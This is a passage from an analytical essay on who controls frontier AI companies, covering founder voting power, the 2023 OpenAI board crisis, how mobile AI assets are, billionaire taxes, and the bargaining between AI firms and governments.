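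The founders' power ends if most of them leave. If fewer than three remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company after that. Directors would serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This would make it harder for an outsider to replace the board quickly.

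### The failed dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's experience in November 2023 shows how much formal control can matter when staff and investors object. A nonprofit board then controlled the company. Investors could not vote on its members, and Altman owned no shares. On 17 November the board dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day. Microsoft, the largest investor and the main supplier of computing, had no vote, but it offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal as a director. Within five days the company had agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had dismissed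 him left the board. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 with three new directors, who are listed in NTD's *Sam Altman Returns to OpenAI’s Board of Directors Amid Reshuffle*.

The board had the legal power to choose a chief executive, and no court overturned the dismissal. But the board couldn't make the employees stay, and without them the company would have lost most of its value. The employees also had money at stake, because investors were preparing to buy some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave credible, since they could continue much the same work with the same supplier of computing.

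Poor preparation may explain part of the failure. The directors gave the staff very little explanation, and a board with clear evidence of misconduct might have kept more of their support. A mass departure would also be harder to organise now that OpenAI is much larger and depends on long contracts for data centres. Even so, the episode is a reason to doubt that trustees without money or a following in the company can remove a popular chief executive. Anthropic's rules give staff a vote on certain questions, which formally grants them some of the influence that OpenAI's employees had to exert from outside the boardroom.

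A founder who can replace the board, as Zuckerberg can, is more secure than Altman was, because directors who dismissed such a founder could not keep him out for long. Even so, staff can limit what he does. In 2018 Google chose not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of employees protested, although Page and Brin could outvote all the other shareholders together.

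### What lasting founder control does to companies

*Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2026) raises four objections to Musk's position at SpaceX, meant to persuade even investors who think he is the best person to run it. First, he may be excellent at increasing the company's value and still take too much of that value for himself, for example through pay awards or deals with his other businesses. Second, he was 54 at the time and might be a poor leader at 74 or 84, and if he died, control would presumably pass to heirs or trustees whom SpaceX has not named. Third, he could sell most of his shares and keep control, which would leave him with less to lose from bad decisions. Fourth, SpaceX promises him his posts without requiring any particular amount of his time.

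These objections are predictions about a company that had not yet listed, but research on older companies gives them some support. In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick found that American dual-class companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the shares, and less when they had more of the votes. The estimates were less certain once the researchers accounted for companies choosing their own share structure. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that newly listed dual-class companies had higher valuations than similar companies with equal votes, but this advantage disappeared over roughly six to nine years.

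The usual defence of founder control is that it protects projects whose value outsiders can't yet judge. In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), the legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani argue that founders keep control so that they can pursue such projects without investors stopping them too early. The argument fits AI well, because a laboratory may spend for years before customers pay enough to cover the cost. But Zuckerberg's record shows that the argument is hard to assess, because investors can't know in advance which projects they should stop. His votes let him spend tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality over many investors' objections, and they now protect his spending on AI.

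Both positions can be right at different times. If founders' judgement is most valuable when a company is young, one would expect an early valuation advantage that later disappears. On that view, Anthropic's plan for the founders' departure is better than SpaceX's arrangement, under which control can pass to heirs. But the Anthropic founders could remain for decades, and Alphabet and Meta have stayed very valuable under founders who control the votes. Two exceptional companies cannot settle the question, and studies of share prices measure investors' gains and losses, not how founders use their political power.

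### A founder whom shareholders cannot stop

Secure control makes it easier for a founder to be active in politics. In a company with equal votes, investors who think that a donation or a quarrel with the government will cost them money can vote against the directors who allow it. Zuckerberg and Musk don't face that danger. Founders can have considerable freedom even without a majority of the votes. Tesla shares have equal votes and Musk owns a minority of them, yet Bebchuk and Kastiel note that he was able to spend substantial time leading DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, because Tesla had never required him to limit his outside work.

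Freedom from investors can also help a founder refuse a government's demands. On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The Class F share makes the promise about business pressure more believable, because investors cannot outvote the founders if a safety decision lowers profits. It protects the company much less from a government, which can cancel contracts or refuse permits no matter who holds the votes.

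Founder control can make political pressure easier to apply. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that negotiators can gain from limits on what they can concede, because the other side then has to accept that no better offer is possible. A founder with complete control gives up that advantage. An official who wants something from SpaceX, for example, has to persuade only Musk, who cannot plausibly reply that his board or shareholders would forbid it.

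How much a founder's control matters depends on the kind of government. A tax or safety law applies to a company whether one person controls it or thousands do. But under personal rule, where a leader rewards and punishes individuals, a single controlling founder is much more convenient for the leader. The founder can keep a promise on the company's behalf and offer favours that a cautious board might refuse. Concentrated voting power therefore makes both capture and discipline easier.

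Shared control should make private bargains of this kind harder. An official who wanted to change Anthropic's policy could not rely on Amodei alone, because the Trust's directors could overrule him. At OpenAI the official would also have to consider the Foundation and two state attorneys general. But these bodies also give governments other points of contact. Anthropic's board includes Chris Liddell, who worked in the Trump White House, and OpenAI's Foundation board has included the retired general Paul Nakasone. Such directors can explain the company to officials and tell it what officials want. A government could also press for friendlier directors or, as China has done with some technology companies, take a small special shareholding.

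## Which AI assets can leave a country

Founders who dislike a government's demands can also threaten to move abroad. The threat depends on asset mobility, the share of an asset's value that survives a move to another jurisdiction.

### Why movable wealth should restrain governments

In *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), the economist Albert Hirschman explains that people unhappy with an organisation can complain, which he calls voice, or leave, which he calls exit. European wealth traditionally consisted mostly of land and buildings, which nobody could take abroad. As trade and finance grew in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, more of it took forms that could move, such as the money, company shares, ships and merchandise listed by Montesquieu, whom Hirschman quotes. Montesquieu and Adam Smith welcomed the change because a ruler who seized property or taxed it too heavily would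 now drive it away. Hirschman thought that by the 1970s the threat of wealth leaving was making it harder for governments to introduce needed reforms.

The political scientist Carles Boix applied similar reasoning to whole political systems in *Democracy and Redistribution*. The poor majority in a democracy can vote to tax the rich. If the rich can take their wealth elsewhere, voters have a reason to keep taxes moderate, so the rich have less to fear from democracy. But if a country is very unequal and its wealth can't move, Boix expects the owners to support authoritarian government. In the chapter *Empirical Evidence* (Boix, 2015), he tests the theory on political regimes and political violence between 1850 and 1990.

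If Boix is right, AI owners who can move their wealth abroad should find democracy easier to accept, and elected governments should find them harder to tax. But his evidence compares countries over long periods, so it can't show whether a particular owner with mobile assets does better than one without them.

### The evidence from Ukraine

Stanislav Markus and Volha Charnysh made that comparison in *Oligarchs, State, and Wealth Defense in Unconsolidated Democracies*, which they later published as *The Flexible Few* (2017). They tracked the fortunes of 177 Ukrainian oligarchs from 2006 to 2012, a period that included the global financial crisis and a change of president. They examined how well holding office, owning mobile assets, supporting political parties and owning media each protected the oligarchs' wealth.

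Neither mobile assets nor public office helped oligarchs protect their fortunes against shocks, but supporting parties and owning media did increase their wealth. Markus and Charnysh attribute this to flexibility, because an owner who works through parties and television stations can change sides or deny involvement when power changes hands, which a minister can't easily do. Nitsova (2025) points out in *Oligarchic Networks of Influence and Legislatures in Developing Democracies* that oligarchs who take office may have to give up their businesses, and that they become obvious targets if a rival wins the next election.

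A smaller study of Bulgaria, *Wealth defence strategies of Bulgarian Oligarchs in the 1990s* (2022), supports part of this. It examined 17 of the country's richest people and found that they spread their risks across several strategies instead of mainly seeking office. It is weaker evidence about mobility because it did not measure mobility statistically.

The Ukrainian result is strong evidence against the view that mobile assets are enough to protect an individual owner, but weaker evidence against Hirschman and Boix's arguments. If a government keeps taxes low because it fears capital flight in general, every owner benefits, including those whose mines and factories can't move, so comparing oligarchs within one country would not reveal the benefit.

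The positive findings are also hard to interpret as cause and effect, since an owner whose fortune is growing can more easily afford a television station. Nitsova also objects to Markus and Charnysh's explanation because she thinks they overlook the possibility that politicians will take an oligarch's money and then break their promises, which is easier when several oligarchs are competing to fund them.

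Political protection can also disappear. According to CEPA, a think tank that studies Europe, Russia's 2022 invasion may have weakened Ukraine's oligarchs more than any anti-corruption reform. The war destroyed industrial assets, centralised political authority and greatly reduced the oligarchs' influence over the media.

Ukraine's largest fortunes were in industries such as steel, coal and energy, so even its more mobile oligarchs owned little that was as easy to move as model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whether AI owners are in a stronger position depends on how much else they would have to move.

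### What an AI company could take with it

The table lists an AI company's main assets. The times are rough estimates for a company that has already decided to leave, and the laws are mainly American unless the table names another country.

| Asset | What moves | How fast | Laws that can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A complete copy of the file | Hours | Export controls; trade-secret law, if someone copies them without permission |
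| Code | A complete copy, though staff may be the only people who understand parts of it | Hours | Export controls on technology; trade-secret law |
| Staff | People willing to emigrate, with their knowledge | Months | Visa rules at the destination; exit bans in countries such as China |
| Compute | Chips, but not buildings or power connections | Months for chips, years for a new data centre | Export licences for advanced chips |
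| Customers | Contracts that a foreign supplier can still fulfil | Days to years | Government purchasing rules; data laws; bans on foreign services |
| Legal seat | The company's registration and head office | Months | Tax rules on companies that move abroad; reviews of foreign takeovers |
| Shares | Ownership, through a sale or transfer | Seconds for a small sale of listed shares | Sanctions; capital controls; exit taxes |
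| Founder in person | The founder and perhaps their tax residence | A day | Exit bans; taxes based on citizenship |

Weights are the easiest part of the company to move, and the law on exporting them is unsettled. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. A later administration could bring back a similar rule, but it would be difficult to enforce because someone would only have to get one copy out of the country undetected.

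Open-weight models catch up with proprietary ones quickly, so a company that leaves with its weights but can't train a successor will soon have little to sell. It also needs its staff and a large supply of chips. Democracies rarely stop their citizens from emigrating, but in 2026 China reportedly barred the co-founders of Manus from leaving the country, after the AI company had moved to Singapore.

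In principle, a company that rents compute can move abroad more easily than one that owns data centres. But long contracts such as Anthropic's would still bind it after a move. It would also have to find spare capacity abroad, and the American government can restrict exports of advanced chips to the places where it might look.

An American company that moves its legal seat abroad may still be American for tax purposes. The law generally treats it as American if its old shareholders still own at least 80 per cent of the new parent. Founders who move abroad also remain subject to American tax if they are citizens. If a very rich founder gives up citizenship, the law taxes most of their assets as though they had just sold them.

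### How much a government could demand

We can use these differences to estimate the most that a government could take before the owners would prefer to leave. Let A be the value of an asset in its present country and m the share of that value that survives the move. If the government demands D, the owners keep the total of A minus D by staying, and the total of mA by leaving. Owners who care only about money will stay as long as D is no greater than

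the sum of (1 − m) × A over all the assets.

This is the value they would lose by leaving. D includes the present value of everything the government will take in future. If the destination would also demand something, the home government can demand that much more.

The following example uses invented numbers for a company worth $1,000 billion. It leaves out the shares because their value comes from the other assets and would be counted twice. It adds permits and government contracts, which the company would lose entirely. All values are in billions of dollars.

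| Asset | Value (A) | m without a ban | Loss without a ban | m with a ban | Loss with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and code | 150 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 | 150 |
| Staff | 250 | 0.6 | 100 | 0.1 | 225 |
| Compute | 200 | 0.1 | 180 | 0.1 | 180 |
| Customers | 300 | 0.5 | 150 | 0.5 | 150 |
| Permits and government contracts | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 545 | | 805 |

Without restrictions, the owners would lose $545 billion by leaving, even though they could take almost the full value of their weights and code. A ban on moving weights, code and staff would raise the loss to $805 billion, so the government could demand $260 billion more.

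The increase is probably larger than that, because the assets depend on one another. Without the model or the people who built it, the company would struggle to keep half the value of its customers. If m for customers fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the loss on them would rise from $150 billion to $270 billion, and the total loss would be $925 billion.

A small laboratory can leave more easily. Suppose it has the same weights, code and staff as the larger company, but rents its chips on short contracts and has no customers yet. It would lose $115 billion out of $400 billion by leaving, or about 29 per cent, compared with 54.5 per cent for the larger company. So AI companies may become less mobile as they grow, sign long contracts and rely more on domestic customers.

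A government that used a ban to take as much as possible might regret it, because founders could start new companies elsewhere, staff who saw the ban coming could leave before it took effect, and data centres not yet built could go to another country. The calculation gives an upper limit on what the government can take from assets already within its reach. It assumes that the owners have no other way to resist, but the Ukrainian evidence suggests that they often have one.

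### California's proposed billionaire tax

California's Proposition 40 tested the threat to leave under conditions that favoured the owners, because Americans can move to another state without changing citizenship and founders can move without relocating their companies. The measure, which a healthcare workers' union put on the November 2026 ballot, would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 per cent on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, including shares in both private and listed companies. Someone with $20 billion could have owed about $1 billion without selling anything, according to Ynetnews' *The ‘Avengers’ won*.

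According to Hindustan Times' *California Voters Reject Unprecedented Tax on Billionaires*, the tax would have applied to people who were resident on 1 January 2026, ten months before the vote, but would have used the value of their assets at the end of that year. Moving after 1 January would not have avoided the tax, so a billionaire could not wait for the result and then leave. But the union had announced its plan in 2025, which gave people a short time to leave before the cutoff.

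Sergey Brin moved his residence to Nevada late in 2025, as Ynetnews reports, and other news outlets reported that Larry Page was leaving for Florida at about the same time. California can challenge a claim that someone has moved, so neither man could be certain of escaping the tax. If both did, the state would lose about a quarter of the $100 billion that the union expected the tax to raise, since Brin's bill would have been $13 billion and Page's nearly as large.

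Other estimates were lower. California's Legislative Analyst's Office expected the tax to raise tens of billions of dollars, followed by a continuing loss of hundreds of millions of dollars or more a year in income tax. Joshua Rauh and colleagues at Stanford's conservative-leaning Hoover Institution put the revenue at about $40 billion and thought that later losses of income tax would outweigh it. Much of the disagreement was about how many billionaires had left or would leave, and how much income tax the state would lose as a result.

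California voters rejected Proposition 40, a tax on billionaires, by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on financial assets unless voters reverse the ban, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback despite big wins*.

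It's hard to say how much the threat of exit contributed to the tax's defeat. Dolan and Iyer report in *California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires* that technology leaders had threatened to move their homes and even their businesses, and the governor, Gavin Newsom, warned that the tax would drive wealthy people away. But opponents also raised more than $333 million through a single committee, while the campaign for the tax raised $33.5 million. The opponents used the money for advertisements that portrayed the tax as a threat to ordinary Californians, so voters heard about the danger of exit partly because billionaires spent so much on the campaign.

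Brin spent heavily on the campaign even though he had already moved to Nevada, which suggests that he did not think moving was enough. He may have worried that California would dispute his move or that other states would copy the tax. He may also have opposed the tax on principle, since he compared it to the Soviet society his family had fled. He combined exit with voice, which fits the Ukrainian finding that owners need political influence even when they can move their assets.

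Californians were still willing to tax the rich. In the same election they indefinitely extended a tax increase on individual incomes above $371,000, and voters in Washington State upheld a 9.9 per cent tax on household income above $1 million, WFTV reports. High earners can move to avoid those taxes too, so fear of departures can't fully explain the result, though a one-time bill of several billion dollars is a much stronger reason to move than a higher annual income tax.

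### How often the very rich move

Most people with very high incomes stay where they are. In *Millionaire Migration and Taxation of the Elite* (2016), Cristobal Young and colleagues used federal tax returns to track Americans who earned at least $1 million in a year. About 2.4 per cent of them moved to another state each year, compared with 2.9 per cent of the whole population. Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu found a somewhat stronger response to California's 2012 tax increase on high incomes. An additional 0.8 per cent of people in the new top bracket left the following year.

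Someone who earns $1 million a year may need to live near an employer or clients. A billionaire with a large shareholding usually doesn't, and the best American evidence on billionaires shows that they move much more. Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson studied the Forbes 400 in *Taxing Billionaires* (2023). Before 2001, a federal tax credit meant that the very richest paid about the same total estate tax wherever they lived. Congress then phased out the credit, so they owed more if they lived in a state with its own estate tax. The number of Forbes 400 members living in those states fell by 35 per cent relative to other states.

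Even so, Moretti and Wilson calculated that most states would gain more from an estate tax than they would lose in income tax from the people who left. An estate tax differs from Proposition 40 because the owner can postpone a move for decades and the state collects only after a death. The study still shows that a tax can drive many billionaires away and raise more revenue than it loses. It also suggests that a national tax, which Newsom proposed instead, would be much harder to avoid, since moving to Nevada would not help.

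When billionaires move within the United States, their companies generally stay where they are. Google still has its headquarters and much of its staff in California, although both of its founders have reportedly left. The state lost a chance to tax the founders' personal wealth, but it can still tax and regulate what the company does there.

### What Russian billionaires lost after 2022

Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, many Russian oligarchs kept money, houses and yachts in Western countries, but this mobile wealth did not give them much influence over the government at home. Markus (2017), in *The Atlas That has Not Shrugged*, concluded that they wanted a more accountable Vladimir Putin and better relations with the West, but had too little leverage over him to get either. They were competing with one another for rents and could not confront the Kremlin together.

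After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze many of the oligarchs' foreign assets, and Russia restricted the movement of money out of the country. Forbes counted 117 Russian billionaires with a combined $584 billion in 2021, but only 83 with $320 billion in 2022. Falling share prices and a weak rouble caused some of the decline, so it reflects more than the lost ability to move wealth abroad.

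The banker Oleg Tinkov is a clearer example of how little wealth an owner may keep after leaving. He was already abroad when he criticised the war in April 2022. He later said he had been forced to sell his stake in the bank he founded for about 3 per cent of its true value. If he was right, m for his main asset was about 0.03, although he himself was free to live elsewhere.

Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, is a closer comparison for an AI business. Its Dutch parent company sold the Russian operations in 2024 for about $5 billion, after the Russian government required a discount of at least half. The search engine and its Russian customers stayed behind. The parent kept a data centre in Finland and more than 1,000 employees, many of whom had emigrated. It became Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI, and investors later valued it at several times the price of the Russian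 business. Skilled staff with access to chips can therefore build another valuable company after leaving most of the old one behind, although Nebius also benefited from a worldwide boom in demand for AI computing.

Most Russian billionaires stayed on reasonable terms with the Kremlin, and many of their fortunes recovered. By 2025 Forbes counted 140 Russian billionaires with about $580 billion in total, almost as much as before the war. Some made money from military orders. Others bought the businesses of departing foreign companies at a fraction of their former value, in sales that the government had to approve.

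## What AI firms and governments need from each other

AI owners also need official approval for things such as power lines and chip imports. Governments want data centres, economic growth and the best models, and only a few companies can supply them. How much either side can demand depends on how easily the other could do without it.

### Structural and instrumental power

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business has a "privileged position" in market democracies. Private executives decide how much to invest, where to build and whom to hire. A government can forbid some of their plans but can't order them to invest, so it has to offer inducements. Voters blame officials for unemployment, so officials consider what business wants even when nobody lobbies them. *Politics is no Match for Business* gives the example of Brandenburg, in eastern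 Germany, where Elon Musk dealt with a social democratic government over a Tesla factory. Brandenburg let Tesla build most of the plant on provisional permits before approving the whole project in 2022.

Political scientists use the term structural power for the influence owners have because a government depends on their investment or services. Instrumental power comes from deliberate political action, such as donations, lobbying and media ownership.

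Pluralists such as David Vogel criticised Lindblom's argument for making business influence look almost automatic, according to Duck of Minerva's *The Structural Power of Business* (2016). Culpepper (2017), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, says earlier scholars struggled to explain why business also loses many political battles. One explanation, from Fairfield (2016) in *Structural Power in Latin America*, is that a threat to investment influences policymakers only if they believe a reform will reduce investment, and even expert economists may disagree about whether it will.

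Fairfield's main example is Chile, where business owners in the top 1 per cent received at least 22 per cent of national income but paid only about 15 per cent of that income in tax. Mass student protests put inequality on the agenda, and in 2014 President Michelle Bachelet proposed a large tax reform. But nobody mobilised on the same scale to support the bill. Businesses warned that investment would fall, and the government conceded core parts of the reform.

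Lobbying and media access make such warnings more persuasive, so Fairfield expects business to have the most influence when it has both kinds of power. An AI company that says a safety law will send data centres abroad is trying to increase its structural power.

### What AI companies need

Electricity is the clearest example of AI firms' dependence on officials. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, is developing a 10-gigawatt site in southern Ohio that OpenAI hopes to lease. The project could cost more than $500 billion, including chips. According to Mint's *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $250 billion financing*, the American government controls the project's power, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, is involved in deciding who gets it.

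AI firms need more than good relations with Washington, because local governments control much land use and state regulators set many of the terms for connecting to the grid. In July 2025 Ohio's regulators ordered large new data centres in one utility's area to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it.

Companies also need chips, most of which come from Taiwan. When the Trump administration put a 25 per cent tariff on some advanced chips in January 2026, it exempted those for American data centres. A company that wants to build data centres abroad may need an American export licence. Laboratories need visas for the researchers they recruit from other countries. In September 2025 the administration imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreigners, but it allowed officials to exempt particular companies.

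Owners have less to gain from a leader's favour in copyright disputes, because courts have decided most of them so far. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could train models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Congress could change copyright law or limit companies' liability for harm their models cause, but either change would normally help competitors too. Power supplies, export licences and visa exemptions suit personal rule better, because officials can grant them to some companies and not others.

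Even an AI company that wanted nothing else from the state would need protection from theft. Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that AI companies could not yet reliably stop the most capable foreign governments from stealing their models, and would need help from national security agencies to do so.

### What governments get in return

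Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had about $410 billion of capital spending in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to the Financial Times. Most of it pays for data centres and the equipment inside them.

Economists disagree widely about how much AI investment adds to American growth. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4 per cent of output but accounted for 92 per cent of growth in the first half of 2025. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist at Goldman Sachs, thought AI investment had contributed "basically zero" over the year. Much of the difference comes from imports. A server from Taiwan counts as investment, but statisticians subtract it as an import when they calculate GDP because it wasn't made in America. Furman also noted that interest rates and electricity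 prices would probably have been lower without the boom, so other industries would have invested more.

The $315 billion increase planned for 2026 is about 1 per cent of American output, so it could add at most about one percentage point to growth, if the companies spent all of it on American goods and services. They will spend much of it on imported equipment and some on data centres abroad. Still, officials who believe Furman's figure have a strong reason to avoid anything that might stop the spending. Share prices are another reason, since many voters' pensions depend on technology companies.

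AI companies have less structural power locally than Lindblom's argument suggests. A data centre employs many people during construction but few afterwards, and its neighbours may blame it for higher electricity bills, so officials who approve it can lose votes too.

Military contracts have grown quickly, though they are small compared with commercial sales. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if Anthropic received the full amount in a single year, it would be only about a quarter of 1 per cent of sales at the company's October 2026 rate, so Anthropic could afford to lose the money in its later dispute with the Pentagon. Some military suppliers depend far more on such work. In 2025 the Army signed an agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years with Palantir, a data-analysis company, and in 2026 it signed one worth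 up to $20 billion with Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. The government accounts for about a fifth of SpaceX's business, which would be roughly $3.7 billion of its 2025 revenue.

Governments want the technology more than these sums suggest. Models that write software can also find flaws in it, which helps both attackers and defenders. In a contest that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, concluded in August 2025, automated systems built partly on commercial models found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. A government whose model is older than its adversary's might miss flaws that the adversary can exploit.

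Civilian agencies are also building AI into everyday work. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies a year of access to their chatbots for $1. The price made little difference to the companies' revenue, but employees who get used to a product may be reluctant to give it up when the companies start charging full price.

### The dispute over federal loan guarantees

Some AI companies have sought more direct help with the cost of building. On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that a government "backstop" could help finance the company's chips. Under a loan guarantee, the government repays lenders if the borrower can't, so lenders accept lower interest and lend more against the same equipment. On $250 billion of debt, cutting the interest rate by two percentage points would save the borrower $5 billion a year, while taxpayers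 took on much of the risk.

Friar said within hours that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and said the country had at least five major frontier model companies, so others would replace any that failed. Sam Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

A letter OpenAI had sent to the White House science office in October prolonged the dispute. The Blaze's *OpenAI wants to make its losses public property* (2026), a hostile opinion column, quotes the letter's request for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees". OpenAI asked for these mainly to help manufacturers of equipment such as transformers, so it was not requesting federal guarantees of its own debt. But it also wanted the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to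 AI data centres, which would have lowered OpenAI's costs.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, had argued in *Artificial Power* (2025) that AI companies were using subsidies and public contracts to reduce their risks. The dispute supports the institute's claim that the companies wanted such help, but it also shows how competition weakens any one company's case for a rescue.

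OpenAI later sought a private guarantee. In July 2026 Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of about $250 billion for the Ohio site, and perhaps another $350 billion of financing for chips. Critics called the arrangement circular because Nvidia would be helping a customer buy Nvidia's products (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). By late August Nvidia had cut the proposed guarantee to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*).

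Private guarantees spare taxpayers at first, but they also make a rescue more likely if the boom ends badly. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Nvidia would have to cover the debt just as it lost a major customer, and other companies that depend on Nvidia might suffer. Governments rescued banks in 2008 because they feared this kind of chain reaction. Sacks's argument works if one laboratory fails, but it is much weaker if several fail together.

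### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, explained in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) why investors who start with a good deal often lose it. Before a foreign company opens a mine, it can go elsewhere, and the host government may offer low taxes to attract it. Once the company has paid for the shafts and railways, it can't take them away. The government can then raise taxes or demand part ownership, and the company will usually keep operating as long as it covers its running costs. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. Chile's government bought majority stakes in the main American-owned copper mines in the late 1960s and nationalised them in 1971.

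Data centres are as hard to move as mines, but they lose value much faster. Suppose a site costs $500 billion, with $200 billion spent on buildings and power equipment that last 20 years and $300 billion on chips that last five. If both lose value at a steady rate, a government that seized the site after five years would get assets worth only $150 billion. Keeping the site at its original capacity would cost about $60 billion a year in new chips, before paying researchers to train new models. A foreign government might not get the chips at all, since the United States could refuse export licences.

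Stephen Kobrin found a similar difference among older industries when he studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries for *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries* (1987). Host governments did not steadily gain power over manufacturers as they had over mining companies. Manufacturers could even gain power over time where technology kept changing and production spanned several countries.

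A government that only wants tax revenue or a basic chatbot can take much of an existing data centre's profit. One that wants frontier AI has to leave owners enough profit to keep investing. Minnesota combined the two approaches in 2025. It ended a sales-tax exemption for the electricity that large data centres use, but extended the exemption for their equipment to 35 years. Companies can't easily cut electricity use at a site they have already built, but they can decide not to buy new servers for it.

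The owners' advantage depends on continued progress. If models stopped improving, a country could manage with old ones for years, and the bargain would start to resemble the one Vernon described for mines. Owners therefore have a reason to convince officials that the next model will matter a great deal, whether or not it will.

Governments can also lose bargaining power. An agency that has trained its staff on one supplier's system and moved its records there has sunk costs of its own, so the supplier can ask for more when the contract ends.

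### Whether infrastructure creates a new kind of oligarch

Some scholars think this dependence has changed what an oligarch is. Cohen (2025), in *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, argues that technology oligarchs differ from industrial magnates because they personally control infrastructure that much of society depends on. Dual-class shares let them run it as they like, and governments that need their services may enforce the law less strictly. She describes their companies as "personal sultanates" and thinks the owners combine features of Winters's civil, sultanistic and ruling oligarchs. Cofone (2026), in *Tech Elites Don't Just Evade the State, They Change It*, agrees that governance is moving from public law into private infrastructure, and adds that AI intensifies this.

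The most direct example comes from a collection of essays, Atal, Taggart and colleagues (2025), *Oligarchic sovereignty*, in which the political scientist Alina Utrata writes that Musk cut off Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, in 2022 to thwart a Ukrainian counteroffensive. SpaceX has disputed reports of such an order. If Utrata's account is right, Musk influenced a war without having to lobby or threaten anyone. Another essay quotes a senior Pentagon official who recalled that the department could not even accuse Musk of breaking a contract. The Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink in Ukraine in 2023, which put it in a firmer legal position, but it still had no comparable alternative.

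Cloud computing creates similar dependence on a larger scale. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 63 per cent of the world market, according to Atal and colleagues, and Indonesia has moved its entire immigration service to Amazon's cloud. An agency can't quickly move such a system to another provider.

Even so, Cohen's comparison with sultans goes too far. Winters classifies oligarchs by who supplies the force behind their property claims, and Musk can't use satellites to defend his shares in court. Cohen herself says that technology oligarchs need a strong and wealthy state to enrich themselves. Control of infrastructure is better understood as an unusually strong form of structural power, which an owner can use within hours, whereas moving investment takes years.

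That power is strongest where customers have no good substitute. Starlink had few rivals in 2022. Amazon is the largest cloud provider, but it has only 30 per cent of the market, and its customers can move to Microsoft or Google if they accept the cost and delay. Chatbots are usually even easier to replace, because several companies sell models of similar ability and an agency can run an open-weight model on its own computers. A chatbot becomes harder to replace once an agency has adapted its security rules and software to one model.

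In an essay for the same collection, Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler argue that the American government increasingly makes technology companies serve its strategy. Competition helps, because each supplier knows that another would take its contracts. Leading companies also lose their positions much more often than powerful countries do. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, also writing in the collection, notes that none of the ten largest companies by market value in 1980 was still in the top ten in 2025, while eight of the ten largest economies were.

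Foreign governments gain less from this competition. Indonesia can replace Amazon with Microsoft or Google, but all three must obey American law. European governments have so far failed to develop their own cloud services, and have used the attempts mainly to negotiate better terms with the American suppliers.

Even in the United States, rivalry among AI companies protects the government from individual owners more than from the industry. Officials can replace one company that refuses an order, but a tax or safety rule that all the leading companies oppose puts much more investment at risk.

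## A model of the bargain between owners and rulers

Rivalry also makes it harder for owners to find a ruler who suits them. Aristotle thought oligarchies were unstable partly because the rich quarrelled with one another, as Washington Monthly's *How to Contain the Oligarchs* (2026) notes. A strong ruler could stop the quarrels but might then rob the owners himself. In *Dictators and oligarchs*, Guriev and Sonin (2009) model the owners' choice of ruler mathematically and conclude that no ruler can credibly promise both to protect owners from one another and to leave their property alone.

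### Weak and strong rulers

The simplest version has two owners. In each round, both choose whether to produce or to prey on the other, for example by bribing a judge to award them the other's factory. The table shows what one owner earns. The numbers are invented, but they meet the conditions that Guriev and Sonin (2007) set in an earlier draft.

| | The other owner produces | The other owner preys |
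|---|---|---|
| This owner produces | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| This owner preys | 2.6 | 1.0 |

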